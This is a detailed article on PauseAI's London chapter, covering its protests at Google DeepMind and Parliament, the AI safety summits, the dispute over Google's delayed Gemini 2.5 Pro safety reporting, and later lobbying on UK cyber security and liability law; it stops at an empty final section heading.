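# PauseAI London: protests at Google DeepMind and Parliament

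## From a stall outside DeepMind to the summit protests, May 2023 to February 2025

PauseAI London is the London group of PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters protest outside company offices, ministries and Parliament, and they lobby MPs. The entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the wider PauseAI movement in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, putting his job running a software firm on hold to do so. PauseAI Global coordinates the national chapters. Joseph Miller directs the British chapter, which in its early years was hard to tell apart from its London activists.

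The idea of a pause had already reached a wide public in March 2023. A week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the labs did not pause. In September the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), that a planned British summit was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI development.

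PauseAI asks for more than the letter did. In *Next International Protest*, a call to action from early 2025, the group says nobody should train a system more powerful than the most advanced existing one until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under human control. The pause would have no set end date, so it could last for years. Today's systems would stay in use. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," Miller told the local reporter Tom Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. To enforce the pause, PauseAI proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

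Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI system much more capable than people would pursue the aims its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. PauseAI's supporters think that such a system could kill everyone if it had the wrong aims. In a survey that PauseAI cited in June 2023, AI safety researchers' estimates of how likely that is ranged from 2% to 98%, with an average of 30%.

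The rest of the argument is that companies are racing each other, as are countries, and anyone who stops alone expects a rival to go ahead. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* concludes that only a treaty can bring about a true pause, and that governments have to meet at a summit to negotiate one. It cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants. Neither fits very well, since both deal with substances already in use, whose damage scientists could measure. The treaty against blinding laser weapons, another of Meindertsma's examples, comes closer, because states agreed to it before such weapons had spread.

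In London, the campaign could protest outside an AI company and, before long, appeal to a government working on AI safety. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has its headquarters in King's Cross, among universities, research labs and technology firms in an area promoted as the Knowledge Quarter. Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and announced an AI Safety Institute there. The institute tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name).

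### King's Cross, May 2023

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, organised the first London protest. PauseAI (2023) published a plan for two sessions outside DeepMind, at lunchtime on Friday 19 May and in the early evening on Monday 22 May. On the weekend in between, supporters would look for recruits outside a London conference on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Stewart hoped the protests might become weekly.

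Stewart wanted the protests to be lawful and friendly. Protesters would keep to the public pavement, talk respectfully with DeepMind's staff and aim for a tone that was "informative, inclusive and even humorous rather than confrontational and disruptive". He planned to print a banner for two people to hold, but he had no time to produce placards in bulk and was unsure what they should say. He planned to hand out copies of the Future of Life Institute's letter instead of a flyer.

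According to the plan, one purpose of the protest was "social pressure on Google DeepMind and other AI companies". The possible slogans also included "Global AI summit, now" and "Global AI treaty, now", along with a call for a global referendum, marked as more controversial. So although the campaign began outside DeepMind, it was also aimed at governments from its first week.

Stewart aimed for up to 30 people. Foot's newspaper report from the time, *Watch out! The robots are coming* (2023), describes two protesters, Stewart and Miller, then a 23-year-old research engineer in AI, with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. Miller gave the same number three years later. "The first ever protest was organised by Alistair. I showed up," he told Foot, adding that there were "just the two of us". Neither account gives a separate count for each of the two sessions.

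Both men compared AI to climate change. Stewart said AI was plausibly the bigger threat to humanity's existence, and Miller thought it had reached the stage where experts warn of the danger and the public begins to listen. Miller also described "take-off", the possibility that an AI system learns to improve itself, becomes better at doing so with each improvement, and progresses far faster than human research. The two stressed to Foot that they were not singling out DeepMind. Campaigners held protests in San Francisco and Brussels to coincide with theirs.

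DeepMind gave the newspaper no comment, so Foot printed a passage from its website about being "responsible pioneers". Two years later, Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that his had been the only outlet to cover the protest. Evidence about the campaign's first months comes largely from one group of local London newspapers and from PauseAI's own announcements, which give precise times and demands but no attendance figures.

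### From the company to the government

On 7 June 2023, the government announced that it would host an AI safety summit in the autumn. PauseAI has since written that its primary goal was to persuade one government to do this, and that the announcement came "just 5 weeks" after its first protest. It actually came nineteen days after that protest, the first session outside DeepMind. The session consisted of two people with a table of brownies, and the timing is not evidence that they influenced the decision.

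The summit gave the campaigners a new person to address, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They called their next London protest for 29 June, from 4 to 6 pm, at the Office for AI, a government unit on Parliament Street in Westminster. This time they wanted Sunak to pause the development of more dangerous AI systems in Britain without waiting for the summit. He had just set up an AI safety taskforce with an initial £100 million, led by the investor Ian Hogarth, who had written in the *Financial Times* in April that "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". Sunak had tweeted that the taskforce would also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability", and the protesters highlighted the contrast.

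A national pause is in tension with PauseAI's own account of the race, in which a country that stops alone falls behind. The protesters answered that someone has to go first. In the PauseAI press release, one argued that a global pause would become far more likely once a single country had adopted one, and another said that even a British and American pause lasting only until the summit would be a huge step. Sunak did not adopt a pause. PauseAI's announcement includes no turnout figure or reply from the government.

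Four months later, on Saturday 21 October, the group met in Parliament Square. It was again asking for a worldwide moratorium, this time as part of protests that PauseAI (2023) had announced in eight countries and expected to be the largest demonstration yet for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". In an interview for *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), Stewart talked about job losses, disinformation and government surveillance using AI, as well as extinction. He said his fears had grown since the spring, but he was slightly more optimistic about politicians because the British government seemed to be taking the subject seriously compared with others. He added, "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough."

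That article, in *Westminster Extra*, also dates the start of the group's protests to "May last year", which would be 2022. This is a mistake, because PauseAI did not exist in 2022 and Foot's own report of the first protest appeared on 26 May 2023.

Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, confirmed in its newsletter that the October protests went ahead, but gave no head count for London. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's organiser recalled that its largest protest up to about mid-2025 had drawn fewer than 50 people, which sets an upper limit. The Campaign for AI Safety newsletter also showed a wide gap between general sympathy and active support. It reported that 60% of the British public backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans in a poll by YouGov and Control AI, another campaign group, while a British petition for a worldwide moratorium had collected 48 signatures.

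The government's position in those weeks was that it was too early to regulate AI. The technology minister Paul Scully, in a statement that Foot printed with his preview of the protest, praised a new government-backed hub for AI standards and did not mention a moratorium. Three days after the protest, a member of the House of Lords quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies. A minister replied, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough to regulate it without acting prematurely. He argued that rules made too soon would create needless friction for businesses or fail to protect people.

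Sunak took the same line on 26 October, saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The government and the protesters started from much the same premise, that nobody properly understood the technology. Ministers concluded that they should wait before restricting companies, while the protesters concluded that companies should wait before building anything more powerful. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the premise as "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), pointing to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

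### Bletchley Park

The summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north-west of London, and PauseAI protested outside. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described pouring rain, high metal fences and police on bikes, on horses and on foot. She could not get close enough to see the grass. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood and did not think the world was on track for that. Rowley did not estimate the size of the crowd.

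PauseAI (2023) called for an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development. It wanted governments to forbid companies to build a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and to apply restrictions, including on hardware, before training begins. It wanted them to act that early because a finished model is hard to contain and new capabilities tend to spread once somebody has achieved them. The group made a much smaller request of companies, which was to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even while competition kept them from stopping alone.

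Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who organised the summit as Sunak's representative, had already rejected the main demand. PauseAI's press release quotes him as saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Meindertsma welcomed British leadership on safety but complained that it lacked urgency, given that forecasters who in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055 now expected it, on average, in 2026. PauseAI concluded from the government's paper on AI safety that the government thought there were many years left to prepare. Sunak told reporters as he came out of the park, "It's important not to be alarmist." He seems to have been speaking generally rather than answering the protesters at the fence.

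At the Bletchley summit, all 28 participating countries acknowledged risks from AI in the Bletchley Declaration, including the risk that people might fail to control it. They also agreed to hold further summits. Meindertsma called the declaration a small first step. The summit did not lead to the pause protesters had demanded, a binding treaty or any limit on training. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, named access to companies' frontier models as another result. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judged the summit more favourably than the protesters did. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that, for all the carping, it had "moved the world forward on AI safety".

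The access was for AISI, which the government announced during the summit. Clifford, who later became vice-chair of its advisory board, told TIME why it was needed. He said governments had built earlier technologies that were equally dangerous, so they could follow their progress, but private companies were building AI, and until 2023 governments had no settled way of dealing with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Some outsiders doubted that it could. Alex Connock of Oxford's Saïd Business School said in *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (Science in Parliament, 2024) that checking new models would be hard once people could adapt and run them on a laptop.

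AISI was a mixed gain for the protesters. It gave people inside government the job of looking for the dangers the protesters had been warning about. But it is not a regulator, and testing each new model presupposes that companies will keep making them.

### Seoul and Paris

PauseAI protested in thirteen countries on Monday 13 May 2024, ahead of the second summit, which was due in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. A draft of PauseAI's announcement (2024) gives the day as Saturday. TIME reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) that around 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in London, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". According to PauseAI, some ministers were not planning to go to Seoul, and the group wanted them to attend and to open negotiations on a treaty.

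TIME described the demand as a freeze on new cutting-edge models that would lift if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. That is much weaker than the ban on superintelligence in PauseAI's own text, and a government with a testing institute could claim to have partly met it. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, also attacked the companies in a speech for their treatment of workers and for "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for freelance work fall since ChatGPT appeared, but she said she came mainly because she feared what later models might do. TIME also reported that experts were split. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, believe AI could lead to extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, thinks people are exploiting fear of the technology. TIME's report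 includes no response from the department.

The Seoul summit did not lead to treaty negotiations. Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary pledges on testing and transparency, and 27 countries signed a new statement. Governments also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to the British government's page *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so other countries were now copying the AISI approach. The pledges did not impress PauseAI, which believed companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. It also regretted that China was not in the network, whose ten initial members were to meet in San Francisco that November. A pause that excluded China would do little to address the group's worry about countries racing each other.

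By then the summits were giving less attention to safety. The Seoul summit had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Seoul Summit*. France, the next host, dropped "safety" from the title and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks, under an organiser, Anne Bouverot, who had likened fears about AI to the panic over the millennium bug. Months before the summit, PauseAI wrote that the regulations it wanted were increasingly unlikely to come out of Paris.

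It still protested, listing 18 cities for the days around the summit. In London about 20 people gathered in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris meeting opened. They called for an "AI Pause Treaty", as Valentine Jones reported in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. Miller, who co-hosted the protest, told her that governments were racing ahead "with no consent from society". He wanted Britain to show international leadership, "especially since the UK's AI safety institute is the biggest in the world". That institute had come out of the Bletchley summit in place of a pause.

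The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris. A leaked draft of the summit's statement had already shown little progress on safety regulation. CSIS wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the most significant change from the Bletchley and Seoul summits was the move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which it meant getting people to adopt AI.

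## The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

PauseAI had been unimpressed by the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledges that companies signed at the Seoul summit. A year later, in its largest campaign so far, it accused Google of breaking them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI still described a moratorium as its "ultimate goal", but "right now" it wanted "basic accountability" from Google.

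### What Google promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. The companies agreed in the preamble, among other things, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits.

Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment. They "should also consider" the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". External evaluators might be independent testers, the company's home government or other bodies that government considers suitable. Paragraph VII commits companies to "public transparency" about how they do all this, unless publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.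 Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing their models' risks.

The commitments give companies a lot of discretion because they don't define "deploy" or set a deadline for publishing anything about a particular model. They define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, so AISI has no special standing under the commitments, even though DeepMind is based in London.

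Paragraph IV comes closest to PauseAI's own programme. In it, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets that threshold itself. PauseAI based its case against Google on paragraphs I and VIII, not paragraph IV.

### The release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental" and saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model and its safety tests. Within days Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests. She said experimental releases were a limited way of collecting feedback and that a card would follow when the model went into full production.

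For *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. A spokesperson told them that Google had tested it before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not say whether either institute had evaluated it. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives its length as six pages, though TIME later reported eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or had a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to all users. Google said it was "inaccurate"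 to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" in the document but did not name them. According to PauseAI's timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google did not name them in further technical reports up to June either, or say whether any government had tested the model.

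### The protest of 30 June

PauseAI returned to King's Cross on the evening of Monday 30 June, two years after its first protest there. Campaigners staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street, Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, thought politicians were being lax and said Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention".

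The protesters demanded that Google accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and independent testers tested the model and exactly when.

Protesters told Loubser about concerns that went well beyond these demands. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, said that AI would "kill you and your kids" without "sensible governance", and complained that AI companies face less regulation than a meat packer or a hairdresser. Hughes talked about law graduates in Germany who were struggling to find entry-level work. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, thought it "an incredibly likely scenario" that everyone would die if anyone built an AI that nobody could control. A missing model card is minor by comparison, but PauseAI argued that if companies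 could ignore their promises while the risks were low, nobody would be able to hold them to account once the risks were high.

PauseAI had announced more than 100 attendees, and 100 people had signed up on the event page, but counts of those who came range from about 60 to about 75. It was still PauseAI's biggest protest yet. It is hard to tell how much of the crowd was local, because earlier that month PauseAI UK had run the movement's first conference in London, for around 60 volunteers from around the world. The chapter's organiser explains in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the chapter uses such events to increase turnout at the protests held alongside them.

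DeepMind said that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" and that it continued "to evolve our model testing and reporting". Foot had printed the same statement three days before the protest, so DeepMind did not write it in response to what happened there. DeepMind did not say in the statement whether AISI had tested the model.

PauseAI revised its account of Google's pledge during the campaign. In an early version of its event page, PauseAI wrote that Google had promised rigorous testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release". In the later version, it wrote that Google had said it would "consider results" from such evaluators "as appropriate", which matches paragraph I. The group also changed its demand from "proper external testing" before release to timely reports on whatever testing Google did. It added that Google had broken two other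 sets of promises "at least in spirit", one made to the White House and the other under a code agreed by the G7 countries. Both versions wrongly date the G7 code to 2025 instead of October 2023.

The corrections made the accusation more accurate, but they did not reach everyone. According to Foot's preview of the protest, PauseAI said companies had agreed to let independent bodies test models before release. Loubser's report after the protest described a promise to test every new model rigorously.

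### The letter to Demis Hassabis

On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, with the same three demands. Volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 signatories, as did Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. (Both articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.) PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories from more than ten political parties, along with four civil society organisations.

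Only 14 of the 63 are MPs, in a House of Commons of 650. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The best known are in the Lords, among them Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Several of the MPs later spoke in a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety.

The letter's three demands all concern transparency, and none calls for a pause, although the letter cites estimates of a 10% or greater chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A politician with no view on extinction could sign it in good conscience, which probably helps explain why the signatories came from different parties. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organiser writes that the group sometimes pushes for smaller measures partly because they add to its influence and credibility, and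 that the letter "helped to establish our voice in British AI policy".

The letter also prompted Google to answer the question it had avoided in April. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google said it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It also said its models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". AISI did check the model, but received it only after its public release on 25 March.

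Joseph Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK knew of other apparent violations and had picked Google because it was nearby. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and Elon Musk's company xAI had published none for its model Grok 4. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed "real regulation". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans for an AI law.

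### Did Google break its commitments?

PauseAI set out its detailed case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which is more careful than the protest slogans. The group accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII.

The wording of paragraph I gives the accusation weak support. It required Google to assess the risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to consider outside testers' results "as appropriate". It did not require Google to use outside testers or to publish anything. When PauseAI quoted the sentence about evaluations, it cut the words "internal and", which makes outside testing look more central than it is. Bankston may be right to suspect that the tests were unfinished, but late publication does not prove that Google ran them late. Google could have dispelled the suspicion by publishing dated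 results.

The text also did not entitle AISI to see the model before its release. The expectation of early access came from Bletchley, where four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given AISI this access.

The timing of the model card falls under paragraph VII and the preamble, which call for public reporting but set no date, so a company could publish a year late and still claim to have complied. Most people would take a promise to report on a model to mean reporting at or soon after its release. On that reading Google was late, though by weeks rather than months.

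PauseAI's case is strongest on paragraph VIII. Because of the words "if at all", a company may answer that no outsiders were involved, but it must still answer, and governments are the paragraph's first example of an outside actor. Google did not answer a direct question in April, mentioned unnamed testers at the end of that month and gave names only in August. Calling this a breach seems fair, because for five months Google had not explained whether any government had a part in assessing its most capable model. Google might argue that the paragraph covers its general process rather than each model, and again there is no deadline. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody has the job of ruling on the question.

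Google's use of the word "experimental" matters because the duty to assess risks before deployment only falls due if the release counts as deployment. In the letter, PauseAI UK argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a car maker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail. Doshi defended the release as limited, but that is hard to reconcile with hundreds of millions of users. Google's own documents also undermine the label. In a footnote to a later edition of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google DeepMind renamed the model it had previously called "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". So the model that got a card in April was apparently the one Google had released without a card in March.

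It is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the March model before its release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lists outside testers of a version labelled "Preview 05-06", and gives three to five weeks as the longest any of them had access. If that label is a date and the weeks led up to it, the testing took place in April and early May, after the March release. Other testers may have had earlier access, and Google has not published dates for the three firms it named to TIME. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about models they released later in 2025. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, including AISI, and Anthropic named AISI and Apollo Research for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta disclosed no outside testing for Llama 4.

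Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought the campaign focused on the wrong thing. He believed that most of the risk comes from companies using powerful models internally before release, so public release is a poor time to demand information. He preferred a report within a month of release, because a same-day deadline could lead companies to rush their tests. He also doubted that Google had broken the commitments and thought Meta and xAI were far worse. After an exchange with the organisers, he accepted that Google had on balance not fully complied, but added that he perhaps didn't care much about these particular commitments.

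The organisers replied that openness about public releases was better than nothing, and that they had leverage there because Google had promised it. If companies can ignore a promise without consequence, their next one is also worth less. The organisers chose Google because it was the only leading developer with its AI headquarters in Britain and because, unlike Meta and xAI, it had a good reputation to lose. Their main complaint was that such a late report suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had used no outside testers. The claim about outside testers goes further than the evidence, since it infers from AISI's exclusion that everyone else was excluded too.

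Stein-Perlman's point about internal use is valid, and the three demands don't address it. A company could meet all three while its own staff spent months using a model that no outsider had examined. PauseAI's central demand would cover internal use, because a pause would apply to building the model.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organiser writes that AISI "notably" had pre-deployment access to the model, "a couple of months after the letter was published". The post does not claim that the letter was the reason, but according to an automatically generated summary below it, the organiser attributes the access at least partly to the letter.

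Pichai's announcement for Google, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, supports the claim about access. Google said it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", though it did not specify how early. It had also obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. The announcement referred readers to a model card that was already available, although Google was releasing Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", the kind of label that had accompanied the delay in the spring.

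The letter came early enough that it could have had some influence. Google had just had to admit to a magazine that the government's testers got its model late, and it had a reason to avoid repeating the experience. But an equally simple explanation does not involve PauseAI. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (December 2025) wrote that DeepMind had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and announced a wider research agreement. If Google normally gave AISI its models before release, it made an exception with Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned to its usual practice with Gemini 3 Pro. Google has not credited the letter, which asked it to disclose who tested each model and when, but did not ask for early access for AISI.

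Google had only partly met that standard. It published safety information at launch and named some testers before a journalist had to ask. But the announcement gave no testing dates, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) again identifies the testers only as "specialist independent groups" in its summary of outside testing. They had tested "a similar earlier version" of the model, which Google judged close enough to the final one for the results to hold.

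Google has kept publishing model cards in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February, and by November the company's index, *Model cards*, included one for Gemini 4 Argon. The index gives a date and a link for each card, but not the names of outside testers or when they had access to the model.

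## Parliament, King's Cross and Downing Street, October 2025 to December 2026

The open letter to Demis Hassabis had put PauseAI UK in contact with dozens of politicians. From October 2025 the group tried to get MPs to speak for it in Parliament and to change the law. Its protests also grew, from fewer than 100 people outside DeepMind in June 2025 to several hundred or more on a march to Downing Street in November 2026.

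### A film and a debate

In October 2025 the group screened in Parliament a documentary by Michaël Trazzi about SB 1047, a failed Californian bill on AI safety. The group wanted MPs and peers to see what a British AI law might contain and how hard technology companies might fight it. The chapter's organiser remembers two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff attending.

The group reached many more politicians on 10 December, when MPs held a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister replies but nobody can vote on the topic. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2025) supports part of this account. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping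 him prepare, and urged all MPs to read the group's briefing.

The organiser believes that three MPs used the group's notes: the independents Mohamed and Shockat Adam, and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. Lake came closest to PauseAI's position. He wanted a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and under democratic control, and he challenged the government to call another summit devoted to safety. Mohamed warned of extinction at length, but he asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. Adam said, "The question is not whether to halt its progression", which is close to the opposite of PauseAI's central demand. He wanted a stronger legal footing for AISI, and he told MPs how "intense lobbying" had killed the Californian bill that was the subject of the October film.

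Most other speakers discussed harm that AI is already doing, such as deepfakes, phone scams, the copying of novelists' work and chatbots that give advice on suicide. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made points similar to PauseAI's complaint about Google. She asked for compulsory advance testing of frontier models and doubted the government's view that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, an objection that applies to any treaty on a pause. PauseAI's answer is that independent auditors would check on every country, but a hostile state would first have to let them in.

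Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government wanted to regulate most AI "at the point of use". He listed the data protection, equality, competition and online safety laws that already apply there, and said AISI had tested over 30 models. He would not say when an AI bill might come, although Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models. In answer to Lake, he said Britain was working with its allies on security standards and norms for frontier AI. He did not mention superintelligence, a prohibition or a new summit. Regulating AI at the point of use does not address PauseAI's main worry, that a sufficiently powerful system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

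### The cyber security bill

PauseAI UK had no AI bill to amend, so it turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on how providers of essential and digital services protect themselves and report cyber incidents. In January 2026 the group sent written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill (PauseAI UK, 2026).

Under the bill, an organisation judges how serious an incident is by factors such as how many users it affected, how long it lasted and how wide an area it covered. PauseAI UK thought this would miss an important kind of warning. An AI system that helps to run a power network might fail in a new way but do little damage. The operator would class the failure as minor, nobody would look for a pattern, and the same kind of system could later fail elsewhere with worse results. The group proposed that a new kind of AI failure should count towards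 making an incident serious, even if staff had contained it. The national team that receives incident reports would then have 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI. Otherwise, PauseAI UK argued, AISI would have to rely on what companies chose to tell it, which the Gemini 2.5 Pro affair had shown was not enough.

PauseAI UK's main concern in its evidence was that the bill did not require operators to be able to switch off an AI system that had gone wrong, or to keep the service running without it. The evidence also covered many other points, including a report to Parliament every two years instead of every five.

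Mohamed tabled the proposals on incident reporting in almost the same words. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), Spencer moved them in committee on 5 February, although he had not discussed them with Mohamed and did not support them. Narayan said that he understood the motive, but that the bill did not single out any other source of risk and that naming AI would give it "undue priority". Spencer withdrew the amendments without a vote. Narayan's argument works against adding AI to the tests of how serious an incident is, but it is weaker against sending reports to AISI, which would not change what anyone had to report.

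When the bill returned to the full House of Commons on 16 June, a new amendment contained only the part about AISI. Under its text, given in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the national incident team would decide whether AI was materially involved. MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and rejected one on Britain's reliance on foreign technology by 255 to 77. The bill had moved to the House of Lords by the next day, and there is no sign that it included the AISI proposal.

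Mohamed and Lake also backed a much bolder clause, which would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven MPs as sponsors, including Labour and Conservative members. This "kill switch" was Control AI's work, not PauseAI's, though it addresses the same worry about switching systems off.

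In the Lords, Beeban Kidron, who had signed the letter to Hassabis, proposed amendments on AI. UK Parliament's list from 21 August includes one to test whether the bill covers chatbots and another to give AISI a part in judging whether a digital service endangers the public. Two weeks later, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had broadened the test for reporting incidents. Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. These powers would go well beyond Mohamed's amendments, but nothing connects them with PauseAI's lobbying.

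### A liability law

In 2026 PauseAI UK also began campaigning for a law that would make AI companies liable when their models enable severe harm, such as an attack on national infrastructure or a biological threat. The group thinks this is the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. A company that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to specify how.

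PauseAI UK asked volunteers to arrange meetings with their MPs for a lobbying day in Parliament on 23 June. Those whose MPs had not replied could fill in a "green card", which is sent to an MP in the chamber to request an immediate meeting. The event page listed 12 sign-ups. The group's main example was a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in February 2026, in which one person reportedly used commercially available AI to take the data of 195 million citizens. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure probably refers to records.

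Liability would do much less to prevent human extinction, the danger PauseAI was founded to address, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue it. The law might still make developers more careful in general, and an MP who thinks extinction is far-fetched could support it. The government has shown no sign so far of taking up the idea.

### The march through King's Cross

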